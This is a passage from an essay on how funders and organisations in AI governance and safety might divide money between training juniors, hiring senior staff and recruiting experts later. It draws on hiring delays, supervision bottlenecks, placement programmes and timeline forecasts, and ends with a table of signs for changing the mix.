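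If another shock led to a law as quickly as the PATRIOT Act, a government that began hiring on the first day would probably still be processing the paperwork when the law passed. Neither beginners nor outsiders still waiting for clearance would be much help in such an emergency. A six-month hiring delay matters much less for a law that takes three years or a treaty that takes ten. Later recruitment therefore competes with junior training mainly for slow decisions, which are also the ones today's juniors are most likely to be ready for.

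Governments could shorten the wait by hiring and clearing experts in advance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggests that agencies do this now, let the experts stay in their ordinary jobs, and call them up when a crisis begins. Its most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps whose members would train together regularly and have job protections like those of military reservists. A working corps would be a good reason to spend less on junior technical staff for emergencies.

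These delays probably overstate the problem for policy work. The institute studied technical specialists, many of whom would need access to classified information, while a think tank can hire an analyst without a clearance. But hiring within AI safety can be slow too. One of the experienced professionals interviewed this year about entering the field described an eight-stage process that took eight months, for a job managing a small team. Employers also had difficulties, such as handling 670 applications for a single post. People who had frustrating searches may have been more willing to be interviewed. Still, employers can choose to use fewer stages, so an organisation that plans to rely on later recruitment could start by improving its own hiring process.

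Contacts and reputation take longer to build than knowledge, so a former Senate negotiator who knows nothing about AI is probably a better outside hire than an AI engineer with no understanding of the Senate. Like Viet Dinh in 2001, the negotiator would need colleagues who knew the subject, and in 2034 some of the best could be people who joined AI governance as juniors in 2026.

### How senior and junior hires depend on each other

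The three options compete for money, but each can also raise the value of the others. The clearest example is senior staff supervising juniors. MATS Research, which runs a training programme for AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that a shortage of senior people who can supervise others is a major bottleneck for technical organisations. Each senior person can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops. Organisations therefore hire people who need hardly any supervision and turn away promising candidates who need some.

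A senior hire is worth more when an organisation is short of supervisors. Suppose an organisation has one senior person and six juniors, and a senior person can supervise three juniors well. A well-supervised junior is worth 4.9 units, roughly the figure in the worked example, and an unsupervised one is worth 2. A second senior hire could supervise the other three juniors, raising their combined value by 8.7 units. If this takes 30% of her time, the value of her own work falls from 8 units to 5.6. She therefore adds 14.3 units in total, nearly twice the 8 she would add in an organisation with no juniors to supervise.

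The same reasoning applies to a programme that wants to double its intake. If nobody is free to supervise the extra graduates, the money would be better spent on a supervisor. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what organisations have published about their hiring, points out that a great research manager doesn't have to be a great researcher.

It's less clear that supervision is the main bottleneck in governance. MATS Research did fewer governance interviews, in which candidates' lack of direct government experience stood out. The review reaches the same conclusion as MATS Research about technical work, but it relies heavily on MATS Research's publications, so this isn't independent confirmation. It found almost no current public information about what governance organisations need, though it did find some unpublished data suggesting demand for experienced political operators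 and for people who combine technical and policy skills.

The numbers entering the two fields are also very different. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. For governance, it lists about 15 to 20 fellowships and guesses that they produce a few hundred graduates a year. At least a few of those programmes accepted fewer people than they had room for. They may have lacked suitable applicants, in which case more supervisors wouldn't have filled the empty places.

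Junior hires also become the next senior staff. Today's veterans will retire or move on, and anyone with ten years of AI policy experience in 2036 must have started by 2026. Outsiders can fill some of the gap, but they won't have spent those years watching which AI rules worked.

Automation could make experienced people more valuable for a while. Ord suggested to Wiblin that even a superintelligent system might start out like an exceptionally bright graduate, without the relationships and judgment that people build over years in a job. He guessed that it could take six months to 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. If it needed ten years, organisations would have less use for beginners but would still want mid-career people. MATS Research's interviewees similarly expected that, in technical work, demand for junior execution roles would fall within two to five years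 and demand for judgment would rise. An employer that responded by hiring no juniors would save money at first but later find senior people even scarcer.

### Programmes that pay off early and late

Depending on how they are trained, juniors may start contributing within weeks or only after years. Soto and Downing (2026) propose one of the faster kinds of training in *New Jersey, Virginia Can Lead the Nation By Building ‘AI Resilience Cohorts’*. Each state would place six early-career technologists in government offices for ten months, at a cost of about $450,000, or $75,000 a person. They would help the state carry out its AI policies, and the office could then permanently hire those who did well.

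If an important decision came in the first year, these juniors would already be working in government, though with little authority. If it came in 2034, those who had stayed would have eight years of contacts. The plan is still a proposal. The authors know of no state that has used the suggested federal workforce money for a fellowship, and much of the work would concern states' own use of AI, which may teach the juniors little about governing transformative AI.

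Placements also teach candidates how institutions work, which governance employers say they lack. MATS Research's interviewees said that candidates learn this through mentoring and internships, because much of the knowledge is tacit. The resulting report rates placements in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks far above policy projects that people complete in isolation.

The benefits of a long degree come late. Suppose the recruit takes the six-year doctorate from the first section and then starts on the slow, steep curve in 2032. Of the three decision dates in the worked example, she misses 2028, has one year of experience in 2033 and has nine in 2041. To match the value of starting work now, the doctorate would have to double her influence in every later year. With Multiplier's leverage weights, it would have to make her about four times as influential, whereas a 20% improvement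 was enough on the ordinary view of careers.

Some government posts require a law or policy degree regardless of experience, but she could do the placement first. If transformative AI still looked distant in 2028, she could then take a two-year degree, knowing better which one she needed. If she started with the doctorate instead and an important bill were introduced in 2027, she could leave, but she would have lost a year in which she could have been meeting the people writing it.

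Short programmes can also help funders find out who learns fast. Some of the organisations MATS Research interviewed wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people as a longer fellowship. Others thought even three months was too short to tell who could work independently. Both could be right, since a month might be enough to see whether someone can write a clear memo but not whether a committee staffer will trust her.

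The simplest way to prevent a shortage of supervisors is to fund a senior and a junior hire together. Soto and Downing suggest that states with few junior posts should bring in a junior technologist whenever they hire a senior one. A funder could do the same by attaching a junior salary to each senior grant and paying for the supervision time. Juniors shouldn't be hard to find, since the Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal, had 3,700 applicants for its 2026 AI safety fellowship.

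### When to change the mix

A funder should decide in advance what would make it change its mind, because after a dramatic month almost any change can look justified. These are some of the signs to watch for.

| Sign | How to change the mix |
| --- | --- |
| Other AI companies report a speed-up like Anthropic's | More senior hires |
| Congress sets dates for votes on a major AI law | More senior hires for the drafting, then juniors for the implementation |
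| Governments agree to slow AI development, and inspectors can check that they comply | More juniors |
| Good junior candidates go unhired because nobody can supervise them | More senior hires who want to manage people |
| Agencies begin to hire and clear outside experts within weeks | More money held back for later recruitment |
| Experienced newcomers to AI do influential work within months | More money held back for later recruitment |
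| Most juniors leave the field within five years | Fewer juniors, or more effort to keep them |

Forecasts of arrival dates are signs too, but a funder can easily count the same evidence twice. A 17 November 2026 edit to *Orienting to 3 Year AGI Timelines* moved its author's median for general AI to around the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. His main reason was METR's uncertain estimate of Anthropic's progress, which was also the biggest reason for the AI Futures Project's November update. The edit also returned him to roughly the date he gave when he first wrote the post, so a funder that had rearranged its grants after each of his changes would have returned to roughly its original allocation.

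Under the hedging formula, the budget should shift gradually as the evidence changes. If new evidence raises the chance of early decisions from 40% to 60% and leverage is equal, the early share of the budget should also rise from 40% to 60%. The funder could make some of this shift without dismissing anyone, for example by moving juniors from long research projects to placements related to a current bill.

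Cutting junior training is harder to reverse than cutting most other spending. A funder that holds money back in 2027 can still spend it in 2029, but the people it trains then will have two years less experience than those it could have trained in 2027. If a programme that trains 100 people a year skips 2027, and 8% of those trainees would have left the field each year, the field will have about 51 fewer people with eight years' experience in 2035.
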